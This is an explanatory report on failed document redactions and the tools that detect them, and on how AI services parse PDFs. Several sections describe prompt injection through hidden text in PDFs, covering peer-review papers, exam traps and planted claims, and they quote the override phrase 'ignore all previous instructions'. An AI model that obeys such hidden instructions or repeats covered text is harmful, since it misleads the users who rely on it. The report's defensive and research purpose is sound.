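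The February blog post, *Recreating uncensored Epstein PDFs from raw encoded attachments*, pointed out that someone who transcribed the encoded characters accurately could rebuild the unredacted attachment. This was difficult because the characters were small, the images were poor, and OCR makes mistakes that a dictionary cannot correct, since the strings contain no words. Three days later, the same blogger reported in *EFTA00400459 has been cracked, DBC12.pdf liberated* that the method had worked on one PDF.

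Each page was already an image, so rasterizing had not helped. The information was visible on the page in a form that people do not recognize as text but software can decode.

grahamg, in *recovering hidden pdf attachments from epstein document release*, who set out to automate the process, writes that the department printed the raw emails and scanned the printouts. The department's January letter suggests a less laborious explanation. Emails had arrived in several formats, and loading them into the review system caused some to appear cut off or "display with symbols". The system may have shown the raw email and exported that view as an image, without anyone using a printer. Wyatt's digital documents that looked like scans make this more plausible, though he was examining an earlier batch.

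The review protocol may explain why nobody stopped the base64 strings from being released. It required reviewers to assess each email and each attachment separately, so one reviewer could redact or withhold an attachment while another released the email that contained the whole attachment in base64. Name highlighting would not have caught this either, because a victim's name is not recognizable in base64.

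### What the Phang filings add

Katie Phang, a lawyer and journalist, sued the Justice Department in April 2026, alleging that it had missed the deadline, redacted documents improperly and withheld records. In November, the department filed a declaration about its review. Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) describes the filing second-hand, based on Phang's own YouTube broadcast. It reports that the department used Everlaw, a platform for reviewing legal documents, and that reviewers were told how to apply and change redactions in batches. The declaration also described a second round of review.

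Everlaw offers generative AI tools, but the filing, as reported, contains no admission that the department used AI software to redact and withhold documents, as Phang (2026) claimed on Substack. Raw Story reported that it was unclear from the excerpts Phang discussed whether reviewers had used the AI features. Reviewers can draw every redaction box by hand on a platform that has an AI assistant, so the use of Everlaw does not show who or what chose the passages.

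Phang also asked why anyone would redact Epstein's own email address. The January protocol required reviewers to leave his email addresses visible, so this redaction broke the department's written rules. Reviewers also had to remove most other people's addresses, so a batch redaction may have removed his by mistake, or a tired reviewer may have done so.

The declaration, which came from the department's chief information officer with a list of 21 records, may not carry much weight. In Raw Story's *DOJ's 'strangest' Epstein response blows hole in Todd Blanche's defense* (2026), the lawyer and podcaster Michael Popok says that it lacks the required statement under penalty of perjury, although the outlet had called it a sworn declaration the day before. Popok also believes that officials probably used Everlaw's translation tool to read foreign-language files, which the department says it never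 reviewed. His reason, according to Raw Story's *Buried detail in Trump DOJ’s Epstein declaration renders it 'worthless'* (2026), is that the software has such a tool. That is a guess about what officials did, and logs of their activity would be much better evidence.

### Finding the cause

The copy-and-paste explanation was simple and easy to demonstrate, and people have since applied it to failures it may not fit. Epstein Exposed's *survivor pii blocklist*, a page from a website that republishes the files, attributes the exposure of victims in the 3.5-million-page release to black rectangles placed over text that was still in the file. Wyatt's findings cannot disprove this, because he examined earlier files. But an exposed name does not show that a rectangle failed, because the name may never have been covered, as happened in DW's transcript.

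An investigator looking for the cause needs the file as the department first published it, because later versions may no longer contain the fault. An EFTA number shows whether the page belongs to the new release. The investigator can compare the page image with the extracted text. If a name is visible in the image, someone failed to mark it for redaction. If it appears only in the text, under a black bar, someone covered it without removing it. If it appears in neither, it may have come from another copy or from an encoded attachment.

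In April 2026, the department's inspector general began an audit of how officials identified, redacted and released the records. The audit could examine the review system, which outsiders cannot do. Different failures need different remedies. Turning pages into images fixed the Virgin Islands complaint, but it would have left the survivor's name legible on the last page of the transcript.

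## How often do redactions fail, and how can hidden text be detected?

People found the faulty redactions in the Epstein court papers by copying text out of the documents by hand. Most documents never get that much attention, so measuring how often redactions fail requires searching a large collection with software and then checking the results. Few people have done this, and the best counts come from PACER, the online records system of the US federal courts.

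### Counts from American courts

*Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures in PACER* (2011), a post by Timothy Lee on the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker, seems to be the first systematic count of failed redactions. Lee's software searched 1.8 million PACER documents for redaction rectangles, which it recognized by their colour, shape and drawing commands, and found them in about 2,000. In a few hundred of these, a rectangle overlapped text. Lee examined those documents by hand and found that the redaction had failed in 194. About 130 of the failures came from commercial lawsuits, where companies had tried to hide sales figures and other trade secrets. Others exposed medical details or the names of witnesses, jurors and one minor.

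The failure rate depends on whether one counts all documents or only those with redaction boxes. Among documents with redaction boxes, 194 in 2,000 had failed redactions, or 9.7%. Among all documents, 194 in 1.8 million did, about 0.011% or one in 9,300. The 9.7% would be more useful to a lawyer who sees a black box in a filing, while a court deciding whether to scan its whole archive would care more about the one in 9,300, because most filings have nothing to redact.

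Lee also found about 3,500 documents in which the filer had replaced sensitive text with strings of Xs. Replacing a word deletes it, so these redactions cannot fail the way a box can. Including them lowers the failure rate to about 3.5% of redacted documents.

The 9.7% may also be too low. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko later compared Lee's method with manual inspection on a sample of pages. They report that it flags every black rectangle as a redaction, and that nearly all of these flags on court documents were wrong. For example, it would flag a thick line under a heading. If half of Lee's 2,000 documents contained only decorative rectangles, the failure rate among real redaction boxes would be about 19%. But Lee thought that most of the boxes were successful redactions, so the true figure is uncertain.

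None of these rates applies to the whole country. Lee's documents came from RECAP, a project that collects PACER files downloaded by volunteers. PACER reportedly held about 500 million documents at the time. Scaling up from Lee's 1.8 million documents gives about 54,000 failures, but only if the files volunteers downloaded resemble the rest. Lee's follow-up post, *What Gets Redacted in Pacer?* (Princeton CITP, 2011), gives some reason to doubt this. It reports that 393 of the 449 documents with redacted addresses came from one district, the District of Columbia. One reader pointed out that federal prosecutors there handle crimes that would go to state courts elsewhere. Another suggested that a volunteer might have been interested in Washington drug cases. A larger sample from the same volunteers would not resolve the question, because it would reflect the same interests.

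Lee concluded only that PACER contained thousands of failed redactions, and probably tens of thousands. The lower estimate seems safe, because there would be more than 5,000 even if the rest of PACER had a tenth of the failure rate in his sample.

Bland, Iyer and Levchenko searched the same archive about a decade later, when it had grown to roughly ten million documents. They found 710 documents, about one in 14,000, with text that anyone could copy from under the boxes. These contained 6,541 covered names and about 140,000 covered words, since some boxes hid entire paragraphs. The rate is lower than Lee's, but the two searches used different software and the mix of cases may have changed, so the difference doesn't show that lawyers had become more careful.

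The same researchers found no copyable redactions in almost 23,000 files from three other collections: freedom of information releases, inspector general reports and historical national security documents. About 1,500 of the files contained redactions. If a tenth of those had failed, as in Lee's sample, the researchers would have found about 150. This is evidence that government agencies redact more reliably than the people who file court papers. The total number of files is weaker evidence, because at the court rate one would expect only one or two failures among that many.

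Some redactions fail because of the software. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko tried 11 redaction tools they found through Google, and two left all the text under the box. The makers of both have since fixed the problem.

### Hidden data in the files of security agencies

Leftover data is much more common than text under boxes. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (Adhatarao and Lauradoux, 2021) sorted 39,664 PDFs from the websites of 75 security agencies in 47 countries by how much metadata was left. About 24% had no ordinary metadata, which the researchers took as a sign that someone had sanitized the file. But 65% of those files still contained hidden information, and only 8% of the whole collection was properly clean.

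One cause was ExifTool, a popular program for editing metadata. When it cleans a PDF, it deletes the reference to the metadata but leaves the metadata itself in the file. Adhatarao and Lauradoux used a simple text search to recover the metadata from all 1,237 files cleaned this way. The other files that failed had been produced without metadata, but other objects in them still identified the author's software. The collection included 82 files from the US National Security Agency, which has written guides on sanitizing PDFs, and none reached the cleanest level.

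The 65% does not measure how often redactions fail, because the researchers did not look for text under boxes. Much of what they found would help a hacker choose a target but would not reveal confidential text. The 24% may overstate how many people sanitize their files, because a PDF that never had metadata looks the same as one that somebody cleaned.

### Is there anything newer?

Free Law Project could produce a better count because it has run its detector, X-Ray, on millions of PDFs, but it has not published a total. On its wiki, it describes bad redactions as a major problem. It says it sees them almost every day, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many documents it handles.

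In May 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, published a large study titled *Unredacted Personally Identifiable Information in Federal Court PACER Documents*. According to the study, a judicial committee wanted to know how often PACER documents contain unredacted Social Security numbers, birthdates, account numbers and children's names. The committee did not ask how often black boxes fail. Its question included birthdates that nobody had covered, and excluded failed redactions of information that isn't personal, such as a sales figure that can be copied from under a box.

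The 710 documents that Bland, Iyer and Levchenko found therefore seem to be the latest large count of copyable text in court records.

### Rectangles over text

X-Ray automates the check that a suspicious reader would make by hand. According to Free Law Project, the program works in four steps:

1. Find the rectangles on a page.
2. Find any letters in the same place.
3. Turn that part of the page into an image.
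4. Check whether the image is all one colour. If it is, report a bad redaction.

In the settlement letter, X-Ray would find the black rectangle and the 24 characters of "Settlement: 40,000 euros" at the same position. The image of that area would be solid black, so the program would report the rectangle's coordinates and the text beneath it.

The image is necessary because many harmless rectangles overlap text. If the sender had highlighted the line in yellow, a rectangle would still overlap the letters, but the image would contain both yellow and black, so X-Ray would classify the line as readable.

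### Pixels where letters should be

Bland, Iyer and Levchenko's software also starts by looking for filled boxes over text, which is fast but produces many false alarms. It then checks the page image at the position of each letter. A visible letter produces at least two colours, its own and the background's. If all the pixels there are the same colour, the letter is in the file but a person cannot see it.

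The same test would also detect white text on a white page if the software checked every letter, not just those near a rectangle.

Checking each letter separately also helps when the black bar has text printed on it. Suppose the sender had printed "CONFIDENTIAL" in white on the bar. X-Ray would find two colours in the rectangle and, if it works as its documentation describes, would accept the redaction. A check of each letter would still find solid black at any letter the white word did not overlap.

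When the researchers inspected the documents their software had flagged, 4% were false alarms. In another 7%, the software had correctly found text under a box, but the text contained no secret, for example because the filer had changed it to "REDACTED" before covering it.

### Extracted text against the page image

PhantomLint, the tool Murray built to find hidden instructions to language models, compares what the file contains with what a person can see, rather than looking for rectangles.

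PhantomLint extracts a block of text and checks whether any part of it resembles an instruction to a language model, such as "ignore all previous instructions". If so, it finds the smallest area of the page that contains the block, makes an image of that area and runs OCR on it. It then lists the words that are in the extracted text but missing from the OCR text. If the suspicious words are among them, it reports a hidden instruction. The area has to be small because the same words might be visible elsewhere on the page, where OCR of the whole page would find them.

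PhantomLint would miss the covered line in the settlement letter, because it runs this comparison only on text that resembles an instruction, and "Settlement: 40,000 euros" does not. Someone checking redactions would have to remove that filter and run the comparison on all the text, which would reveal the whole line.

Murray tested PhantomLint on three sets of documents. He made 26 files himself (16 PDFs and 10 web pages) using nine ways of hiding text, and PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in every one. He also collected 119 real documents, mostly CVs and academic papers. PhantomLint found the instruction in all 113 documents where it was hidden and correctly ignored the other six, where it was visible. Finally, he ran it on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML, a large machine learning conference. It flagged three papers, all false alarms, a rate of 0.092%.

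The detection rate is less impressive than it looks because Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for phrases common in hidden instructions, and some of those phrases are also on the list that PhantomLint uses to decide what is suspicious. The test shows that the program can distinguish hidden text from visible text, but not that it would recognize an instruction in unfamiliar words.

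Murray tested PhantomLint on the ICML papers because the conference's organizers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, but the program found none. The writers may have removed the instructions before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them.

The low false-alarm rate also depends on the filter. All three false alarms came from OCR misreading text near a phrase that resembled an instruction. In two cases the text contained letters outside the English alphabet, and in the third it was very small. Without the filter, an OCR mistake anywhere in a paper could cause a false alarm, so a version for redactions would probably have a much higher false-alarm rate.

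OCR also takes time. On a 2021 laptop, PhantomLint needed about 68 seconds per conference paper and about 44 seconds per document in the collection of mostly short CVs. At 44 seconds each, the ten million court documents would take the same laptop almost 14 years, even with the filter. This helps explain why people who search large archives start by looking for rectangles.

### Suspicious objects in the file

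A detector can also be trained to recognize signs of hiding in the PDF's own instructions. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) presents one that counts features such as text placed off the page, white text, tiny fonts and uses of the invisible text mode. It combines these counts with features of the extracted text to estimate how likely the file is to contain a hidden instruction.

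The dataset contains 29,322 one-page PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents, including memos, invoices and course handouts. A third of the files contained a hidden instruction. The rest were clean originals or "confounders", which are harmless variants of the same base documents. The confounders make it harder for a detector to succeed by recognizing how the files were produced. All versions of a document went into the same set, either training or test, so memorizing training documents would not help the detector on the test.

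The test set had 2,919 files. The detector found 971 of the 973 files with hidden instructions (99.8%). It also wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files (4%).

Thienpreecha and Subramanian also report 95.9% accuracy on a set of the 973 files with instructions and their 973 confounders, which means 79 or 80 mistakes, two of them missed instructions. If the detector used the same cut-off in both tests, nearly all of its 78 false alarms must have come from the confounders, at a rate of about 8%, and almost none from the unaltered originals. Real archives contain many files that people have edited, converted and stamped, so the 8% may be the better guide to how the detector would behave there.

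The main detector reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Two models that used only the PDF's structure did much worse, scoring 0.50 and 0.65. PromptGuard, a Meta classifier that received only the extracted text, found 25% of the instructions.

One text-only model scored perfectly because it had learned to recognize artificial wording, including a fixed marker phrase placed around each hidden instruction. Thienpreecha and Subramanian therefore discount the result, and they removed the markers before training their main detector.

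They also tested the detector on hiding methods absent from its training data. It did well on several but poorly on acrostics, in which letters spread through ordinary text spell out the instruction. When comparing a file containing an acrostic with its harmless counterpart, it scored the acrostic file higher only 42% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The collection contains no scans or documents from real organizations. It also doesn't include black boxes as a hiding method, so there is no reason to expect the detector to flag the settlement line.

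### When most alarms are false

Failed redactions are so rare that even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than real finds. At the rate in Bland, Iyer and Levchenko's court archive, a million filings would contain about 71 bad files. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.092% of the others would add about 920 false alarms, while one that flagged 4% would add about 40,000. (The 4% that Bland, Iyer and Levchenko report for their own software is a different measure. It is the share of flagged documents that were wrong, so it already takes into account how rare real failures are.)

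Someone ran a detector over the released Epstein files and built a database with 616,233 passages labelled "bad_overlay", supposedly text under a faulty redaction box. *DATA QUALITY AUDIT* (2026), an anonymous report from a community website, judged that about 500 of them, or 0.08%, were clearly substantive and dismissed about 98% as noise.

The audit attributes most of the noise to OCR. The black boxes were part of the page images, and the words in an OCR layer do not always line up with the printed ones. If a box began just after the word "Settlement" in a scan of the letter, the software might read the end of the word as "ment" and place it slightly inside the box. A detector that looks for text overlapping a dark area would then report "ment" as hidden, even though the box did not cover it.

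The flagged passages fit this explanation. More than half had fewer than ten characters, and only 2,840 contained at least two common English words. Nearly 90% came from one data set. Another 62,009 documents had such flags but no sign of a proper redaction, and the audit concludes that they almost certainly had no redactions at all.

The detector gave each passage a confidence score, but the score mostly reflected length. In a sample of 20 passages that scored above 0.95, the auditor judged 60–70% to be noise, fragments or standard wording.

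Decorative rectangles cause false alarms in other collections. Lee's method, which flags any black rectangle, was wrong about 30% of the time on freedom of information releases, compared with nearly 100% on court documents, because court papers are full of lines and bars unrelated to redaction. Searching for words also causes false alarms. When Lee's software looked for strings of Xs, it flagged the company name "Exxon".

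The audit's figures also need some caution, because the audit is anonymous and its estimates rest on the auditor's reading of small samples. Its closing summary gives about 55,000 passages of 11 to 50 characters, but its table lists more than 260,000. The figure of 500 is therefore best read as "very few" rather than as an exact count.

The 500 are not necessarily failed redactions either. "Substantive" means that the passage was long and made sense, which is also true of visible text that OCR has placed too close to a bar. According to a note added two days later, the label reflects garbled OCR around bars in the image, not hidden text.

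A rule that discards short passages can also discard real leaks. The audit recommended reviewing passages with more than 100 characters and a confidence score above 0.95, about 3,500 passages. The settlement line has 24 characters, and most names and account numbers are even shorter, so a reviewer who followed this advice would miss them.

### What each method misses

| Method | Misses |
|---|---|
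| Rectangles over text | OCR text under a bar that is part of a scan, and white, tiny or invisible text with no rectangle over it |
| One colour at each letter | Text covered by a picture or pattern, and visible letters for which the file stores different characters |
| Extracted text against OCR | Text that the extractor skips, and visible words that it returns in the wrong order |
| Classifying PDF objects | Hiding methods unlike those in the training files |

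The wrong-order problem comes from Liu and Ming, who built 25 kinds of PDF in which the extracted text differs from the page. In some of them, nothing is hidden. A table can look normal to a person while the extractor reads down the columns instead of across the rows. If the letter had a table of payments, the amounts could end up beside the wrong names. PhantomLint would miss this error because it checks only for words that OCR failed to find, and OCR would find every word. Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that flags all 25 kinds, but they tested it on the same PDFs they had designed its rules for.

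Lee recommends copying and pasting as an easy test that catches most failures but not all. For example, it finds nothing in a scan with no text layer, even if a reader can drag the box off the image. Lee's stricter test is to delete the rectangles and look at the page. His own count could not detect failures in scans without a text layer, which is one reason to treat 194 as a minimum.

None of the four methods, as their makers describe them, searches a PDF's earlier versions or attached files. Free Law Project also warns about clues in a document's table of contents, index and metadata, which X-Ray does not check.

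When X-Ray finds nothing, it prints an empty pair of braces, `{}`. It would print this for a letter if the sender had deleted the settlement line, and probably also for a scanned letter with a black bar in the image and the full line in the OCR layer, because that page has no drawn rectangle to find. The result rules out only text left under a drawn rectangle, and only if the program has read the page correctly.

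Running a second tool helps most if it works differently from the first, including in how it reads the file. X-Ray and PhantomLint use different tests, but both read the file with PyMuPDF, which skips switched-off layers by default. Murray therefore made PhantomLint switch the layers on before reading the text. Without this step, two tools could both miss the hidden text and report a clean file.

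## What does a language model receive when it is given a document?

A detector's clean result protects the settlement figure only if the AI system that later receives the letter reads the file the way the detector did. AI systems vary in how they read files, and even one service may handle two uploads of the same letter differently, depending on the file format, the page count and where in the product the user uploads it.

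### Five routes to a model

Suppose the letter is a born-digital PDF with a black rectangle drawn over "Settlement: 40,000 euros".

Some systems give the model only extracted text. A parser copies the characters out of the file and sends them to the model as plain text, so the model receives the settlement line but no sign of the bar.

*Extracted text with page images.* The service also makes an image of each page. The model receives the settlement line in the text and the black bar in the image.

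If the model is given only page images, it receives the black bar but not the words beneath it. A user can ensure that the model gets only an image by uploading a screenshot of the letter.

With optical character recognition (OCR), software makes an image of the page, transcribes it and sends the model the transcript. If a bar covers a line of text, OCR can't read it, so the model doesn't receive that line and usually receives no sign that anything is missing.

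When a system uses a retrieval index, the model receives only the stored passages that match a question. If the system built the index from extracted text, the index includes words that are covered on the page, and those words make the passage easier to find. For example, the question "How much was the settlement?" matches a passage containing "Settlement: 40,000 euros" better than the same passage without that line.

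| Route | Does the model receive the black bar? | Does it receive "40,000 euros"? |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text only | No | Yes |
| Extracted text with page images | Yes | Yes |
| Page images only | Yes | No |
| OCR output | Usually not | No |
| Passages from a retrieval index | Only if the index also keeps page images | Yes, if the index holds extracted text and the search picks the passage |

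The answers would be the same for a blackened scan that still had its old OCR text.

### What the providers send

The three largest American providers now describe giving a model both the text extracted from a PDF and an image of each page. Their developer documentation covers the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the API "extracts both text and page images and sends both to the model", for GPT-4o and later models that can process images. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes turning each page into an image and supplying it with the page's extracted text. Google's *Document understanding* lists the same combination for Gemini 3 models.

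Google describes the extracted text as new with Gemini 3, which suggests that earlier Gemini models received only page images. If so, when a company switched to the newer model, that model began receiving the figure in the settlement letter, which the earlier one had not. Google doesn't charge for the extracted text, so the company would not have noticed the change on its bill.

Developers who use OpenAI's API can choose the level of detail in the page images, but OpenAI includes the text at every level. A developer who wants the model to receive only what a person can see would have to convert the pages to images before sending them.

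A PDF's length can affect what the model receives. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the model in the Claude app gets text and visual elements from PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text from PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. The API accepts up to 600 pages per request, with an image of each page. If someone uploads the settlement letter to the app as part of a 300-page PDF, the model receives the settlement line but not the black bar. Liu and Ming observed a similar switch in a commercial web chat product, where the model's input included hidden text for longer PDFs but not for short ones.

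Word and PowerPoint files usually become plain text. OpenAI's API extracts only the text from them, as does Anthropic's Claude app. Google does the same for every format except PDF. If someone drew a black shape over the settlement line in Word, the model would therefore receive the line without the shape. None of the three companies' pages mentions whether the extracted text includes tracked deletions, comments or speaker notes, so a user would have to test this with a harmless file.

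For spreadsheets, OpenAI's API reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary written by a model. The documentation does not cover hidden sheets. If the API reads them like any other sheet, it would have picked up roughly the first thousand people listed on the Northern Irish police service's hidden sheet.

In ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, a PDF attached to a prompt reaches the model as text and images, according to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*. The same PDF stored in a project, or added as background knowledge to a custom chatbot, reaches it as text only. The service gives the model up to 110,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of uploaded text directly, and also sends all the text to a private search index. A one-page letter fits within that limit, but if the letter is near the end of a 900-page file, the settlement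 line reaches the model only when a search finds it. The guide describes models that OpenAI has since replaced, so these limits may have changed.

Microsoft is less specific about Copilot. Microsoft (2026) listed a feature on its product roadmap that lets Copilot use pictures embedded in Word, PowerPoint and PDF files, and had marked it as launched by August. *Copilot Chat can now better match search results from Scanned PDFs* (Microsoft, 2026) implies that Copilot can search text recovered from page images. Neither entry describes sending the model a picture of every page.

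Unlike a page image, a document's embedded pictures don't include rectangles drawn on the page, so Copilot could receive every picture in the settlement letter without receiving the bar. Embedded pictures also carry a risk, because Office files often keep the cropped-off parts of a photograph. A system that reads the stored picture instead of the displayed one might receive those parts. It is unclear whether Copilot does this.

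In some services, the route depends on the model. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, passes a PDF straight to any model that accepts PDFs. For other models, it runs OCR by default, but developers can instead choose a free tool that converts PDFs to simple formatted text. Switching to a cheaper model may therefore change whether the settlement figure reaches the model, even if the letter is handled the same way before upload.

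### Common parsers

Many companies run their own parser and send the model its output instead of relying on a provider's file upload, so the choice of parser determines what the model receives. Thienpreecha and Subramanian argue that the parser's version of a file may matter more for security than the version the user sees.

Liu and Ming ran six parsers on their 25 test PDFs. LlamaParse returned the wrong or hidden text from 10 files, OpenDataLoader from 11, PDFMiner and Unstructured from 17, Docling from 18 and PyPDF from 20.

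Eleven of the 25 files hid text from the reader, and one method was to cover the text with something else. PyPDF and PDFMiner, two widely used free libraries, returned the hidden text from all 11. Both recover whatever is in the text layer without checking whether a person could see it, so either one should return the settlement line.

The other four are more elaborate converters, and they left out some of the hidden text. OpenDataLoader's advertised filter for text that does not appear on the page stopped several of the hiding methods but missed several others. A parser with a low total may not check visibility, because some parsers failed on the files with damaged fonts. Docling and Unstructured can also work from page images, but Liu and Ming tested them in text mode.

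Each parser makes its own pattern of mistakes on the test files, so Liu and Ming could also use the files to infer which parser a service probably runs. A customer could do the same with a vendor that will not say how it reads documents.

### Why the answer carries no warning

After text extraction, the relevant part of the settlement letter might look like this:

```
Thank you for your letter of 3 February.
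Settlement: 40,000 euros
Half of the settlement, 20,000 euros, is due in March.
```

The parser has discarded the rectangle that covered the line, and usually the fonts, colours and positions as well, so the line now looks like those around it. A model that includes the 40,000 euros in a summary is summarizing its input correctly. It can't warn the user, because nothing in the input shows that the line was covered.

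A proper redaction can be equally hard to notice in extracted text. If the sender had deleted the line and put a plain black box in its place, the model would receive the first and third lines with nothing between them. Some redaction tools print a label such as "redacted" on the box, and if they store the label as text, the parser passes it on to the model. Without a label, a text-only model cannot tell a redacted letter from one that never had the line. So a redaction did not necessarily work just because a chatbot's answer contains no warning.

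A model that also receives the page image could in principle compare it with the extracted text, detect that the settlement line is missing from the image, and report this. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's documentation describes such a check, or any markup showing which extracted words are visible. A user who asks for a summary isn't asking for this comparison either.

### When text and image disagree

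Researchers have studied what models do when a picture and its accompanying text conflict, though mostly with photographs. *Words or Vision* (2025) tested ten models that process both images and text on tasks that depended on the image. When the text was wrong, the models followed it too often, and their performance fell sharply. Larger language models showed this bias toward text slightly less, and the order of the text and image could make it worse. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats the preference for text as a general tendency of current models.

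Models can also favor a picture over text. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025), researchers showed models a picture with a caption that contradicted it and asked them to report what the caption said. Several models described the picture instead. These were fairly small research models, and today's commercial models may favor the picture more or less than they did.

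A failed redaction is also an easier case than these experiments, because the black bar hides the amount in the picture without contradicting the "40,000 euros" in the text. The picture and the text would conflict if the sender had instead covered the line with a white patch reading "Settlement: 4,000 euros".

Liu and Ming tested this kind of conflict on seven commercial services in March 2026, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They made documents in which the page showed one answer to a question and the extracted text gave another. They tried each combination of test method and service ten times. In 100 of the 161 combinations, the service gave the answer from the extracted text at least once, and in 96 of those 100 it did so at least eight times.

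### What tests have measured

The providers' own descriptions imply that text under a black box reaches the model whenever the parser returns it. Nobody seems to have published a test that measures how often chatbots then repeat the hidden text, using a collection of real failed redactions.

The only direct account is an anecdote, the forum post about the drawings, *My team discovered something this week*. The writer believed that the sender had used a black highlighter and then flattened the file, which merges the highlights into the page so they can't be moved. Flattening evidently left the company's name in the text. ChatGPT did not name the company after the drawings were properly redacted, which makes it less likely that it had guessed the name from the drawings the first time.

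Liu and Ming's summary tests come closer to measuring what a model receives. They planted a false claim in the extracted text of each document and asked the seven services for a summary. The claim appeared at least once in 69 of 91 pairings of method and service. Eleven of the 13 methods hid text from the reader. Even if the other two succeeded in all 14 of their pairings, hidden text must have reached the model in at least 55 of the remaining 77. When they removed the hidden material and reran the documents, none of 1,260 runs produced the planted claim or answer, so the models were not inventing it.

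Covered text was one of the 11 hiding methods, and these totals do not give its results for each service. The planted claims were also meant to stand out in a summary and often took up a whole paragraph, while the settlement line is very short. But people who upload a settlement letter tend to ask about the settlement.

### Exams with hidden questions

Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues used hidden text to catch students who cheat with AI (*DOPE*, 2026). They put altered questions into the files of 1,826 exams, while the pages still showed the originals. A student who uploaded the file to a chatbot and copied the result might hand in an answer to the hidden question instead of the visible one. Twelve graduate students who compared normal and altered exams identified the altered ones 51.3% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

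The researchers uploaded the exams to two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models. When they combined all their methods, they detected 91.4% of the AI-written submissions, with a false-alarm rate of 8.7%. Using invisible text alone, they detected 74.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 14.2%.

One of the methods covers the text in the file with a picture of the original question, much as the rectangle in the failed redaction covers the settlement line. Used alone, this overlay was the weakest method, with a detection rate of 69.8% and a false alarm rate of 16.7%. Even after subtracting the false alarms, more than half of the submissions followed words that no person could see on the page. If the services handled PDFs then as they do now, the models also had page images showing the real questions.

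The headline figure of 96.3% is harder to interpret because it combines refusals and gibberish with answers to the hidden questions. It is the share of attempts in which the exam either stopped the model from helping or led it to wrong answers. The detection rates are better evidence that models use hidden text. Shekhar and colleagues also warn that screenshots largely defeat the method, which is expected if the model then receives only what a person sees.

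### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, The Japan Times reported that the Nikkei newspaper had found hidden instructions in 17 research papers from 14 universities. The instructions were in white or extremely small text and were meant to make AI systems review the papers favourably.

Whether such instructions work has depended on the test. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple white text could strongly affect AI-written reviews. *ChatGPT* (2025), a later paper on AI in peer review, reports that the experiment used 1,000 conference papers and that some models accepted every one. Keuper had first converted the papers to plain formatted text, so the white words looked like any others when they reached the models.

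Other researchers saw little effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested GPT-4o with an instruction taken from a real paper. The model did not follow the request to leave out negative points, and it gave favourable reviews even without the instruction. In Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), hidden instructions made no difference when the user had explicitly asked for criticism.

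The model may still have received the hidden text in these failed cases, because a model can receive an instruction and not follow it, especially when it conflicts with the user's request. A model can reveal the settlement figure just by answering the user's question, without following any hidden instruction. Tests of hidden instructions may therefore underestimate how readily a model would repeat a covered fact.

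The largest trial outside a laboratory took place at the 2026 ICML conference. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organizers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), describe how they caught reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. For each submitted paper, they picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to use both in the review. The chance of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a review was very unlikely to contain both by coincidence.

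The organizers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, and a person checked each one. The organizers rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. In earlier trials, most leading models had followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the result may depend on how a model reads the PDF, which is consistent with the difference between receiving text and receiving page images.

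The 795 reviews show that hidden text in a document uploaded to an ordinary chatbot can reach the model and affect its answers. They can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used AI and removed the phrases, or used a system that never received the hidden text.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions. One reviewer found them by converting PDFs to Word, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. The conversion extracted the hidden text, as a parser does when it prepares a document for a model, and let him see it.

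### How one upload becomes many copies

Once a parser has extracted the settlement line, the PDF is no longer the only place that contains it. A single upload can produce:

- the uploaded file
- a file or database entry with the extracted text
- passages in a retrieval index
- a stored copy of the prompt, which contains the text
- the model's answer, and later answers that build on it
- logs that record requests, answers or errors

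Some of these copies exist to save money. Anthropic lets developers upload a PDF once and refer to it in later requests, and recommends caching PDFs that they ask about repeatedly. OpenRouter can return the parsed content with the model's answer, so the developer can send it back next time instead of paying for parsing again.

If OpenRouter parses a PDF successfully but every available model then fails, the error message still includes the parsed content. Programs routinely log error messages, so if the parser returns covered text, the settlement figure could end up in a developer's error log even though no model answered a question about the letter.

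Providers keep uploads for different lengths of time. Google keeps files uploaded through its developer service for 48 hours, according to the May 2026 version of its *Document understanding*. Microsoft stated on a support page in late 2025 that it deletes uploads to the consumer version of Copilot within 30 days, but *Why can't I upload PDFs, Word and Excel into Copilot*, an answer on its question-and-answer site, gives 18 months. The policy may have changed, or one of the statements may be wrong.

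These periods apply to the uploaded file, not to a summary that a user has pasted into an email or to text that the user's company has indexed. If the sender notices the mistake and replaces the letter with a properly redacted version, an index built from the original letter can still return the figure until someone deletes or rebuilds the entry.

Copies that a model has reworded are the hardest to find. Searching the company's files for "40,000" would miss a summary that described the settlement as "forty thousand euros" or "just under half of last year's legal budget".

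### Separate text files in lawsuits

Lawyers were separating the image of a page from its text long before chatbots. In American lawsuits, each side often hands over its documents as page images, with a text file for each document. A load file links the images to the matching text in the other side's software and lists details such as the author, date and subject line. Lawyers look at the images on screen, while the software searches the text files.

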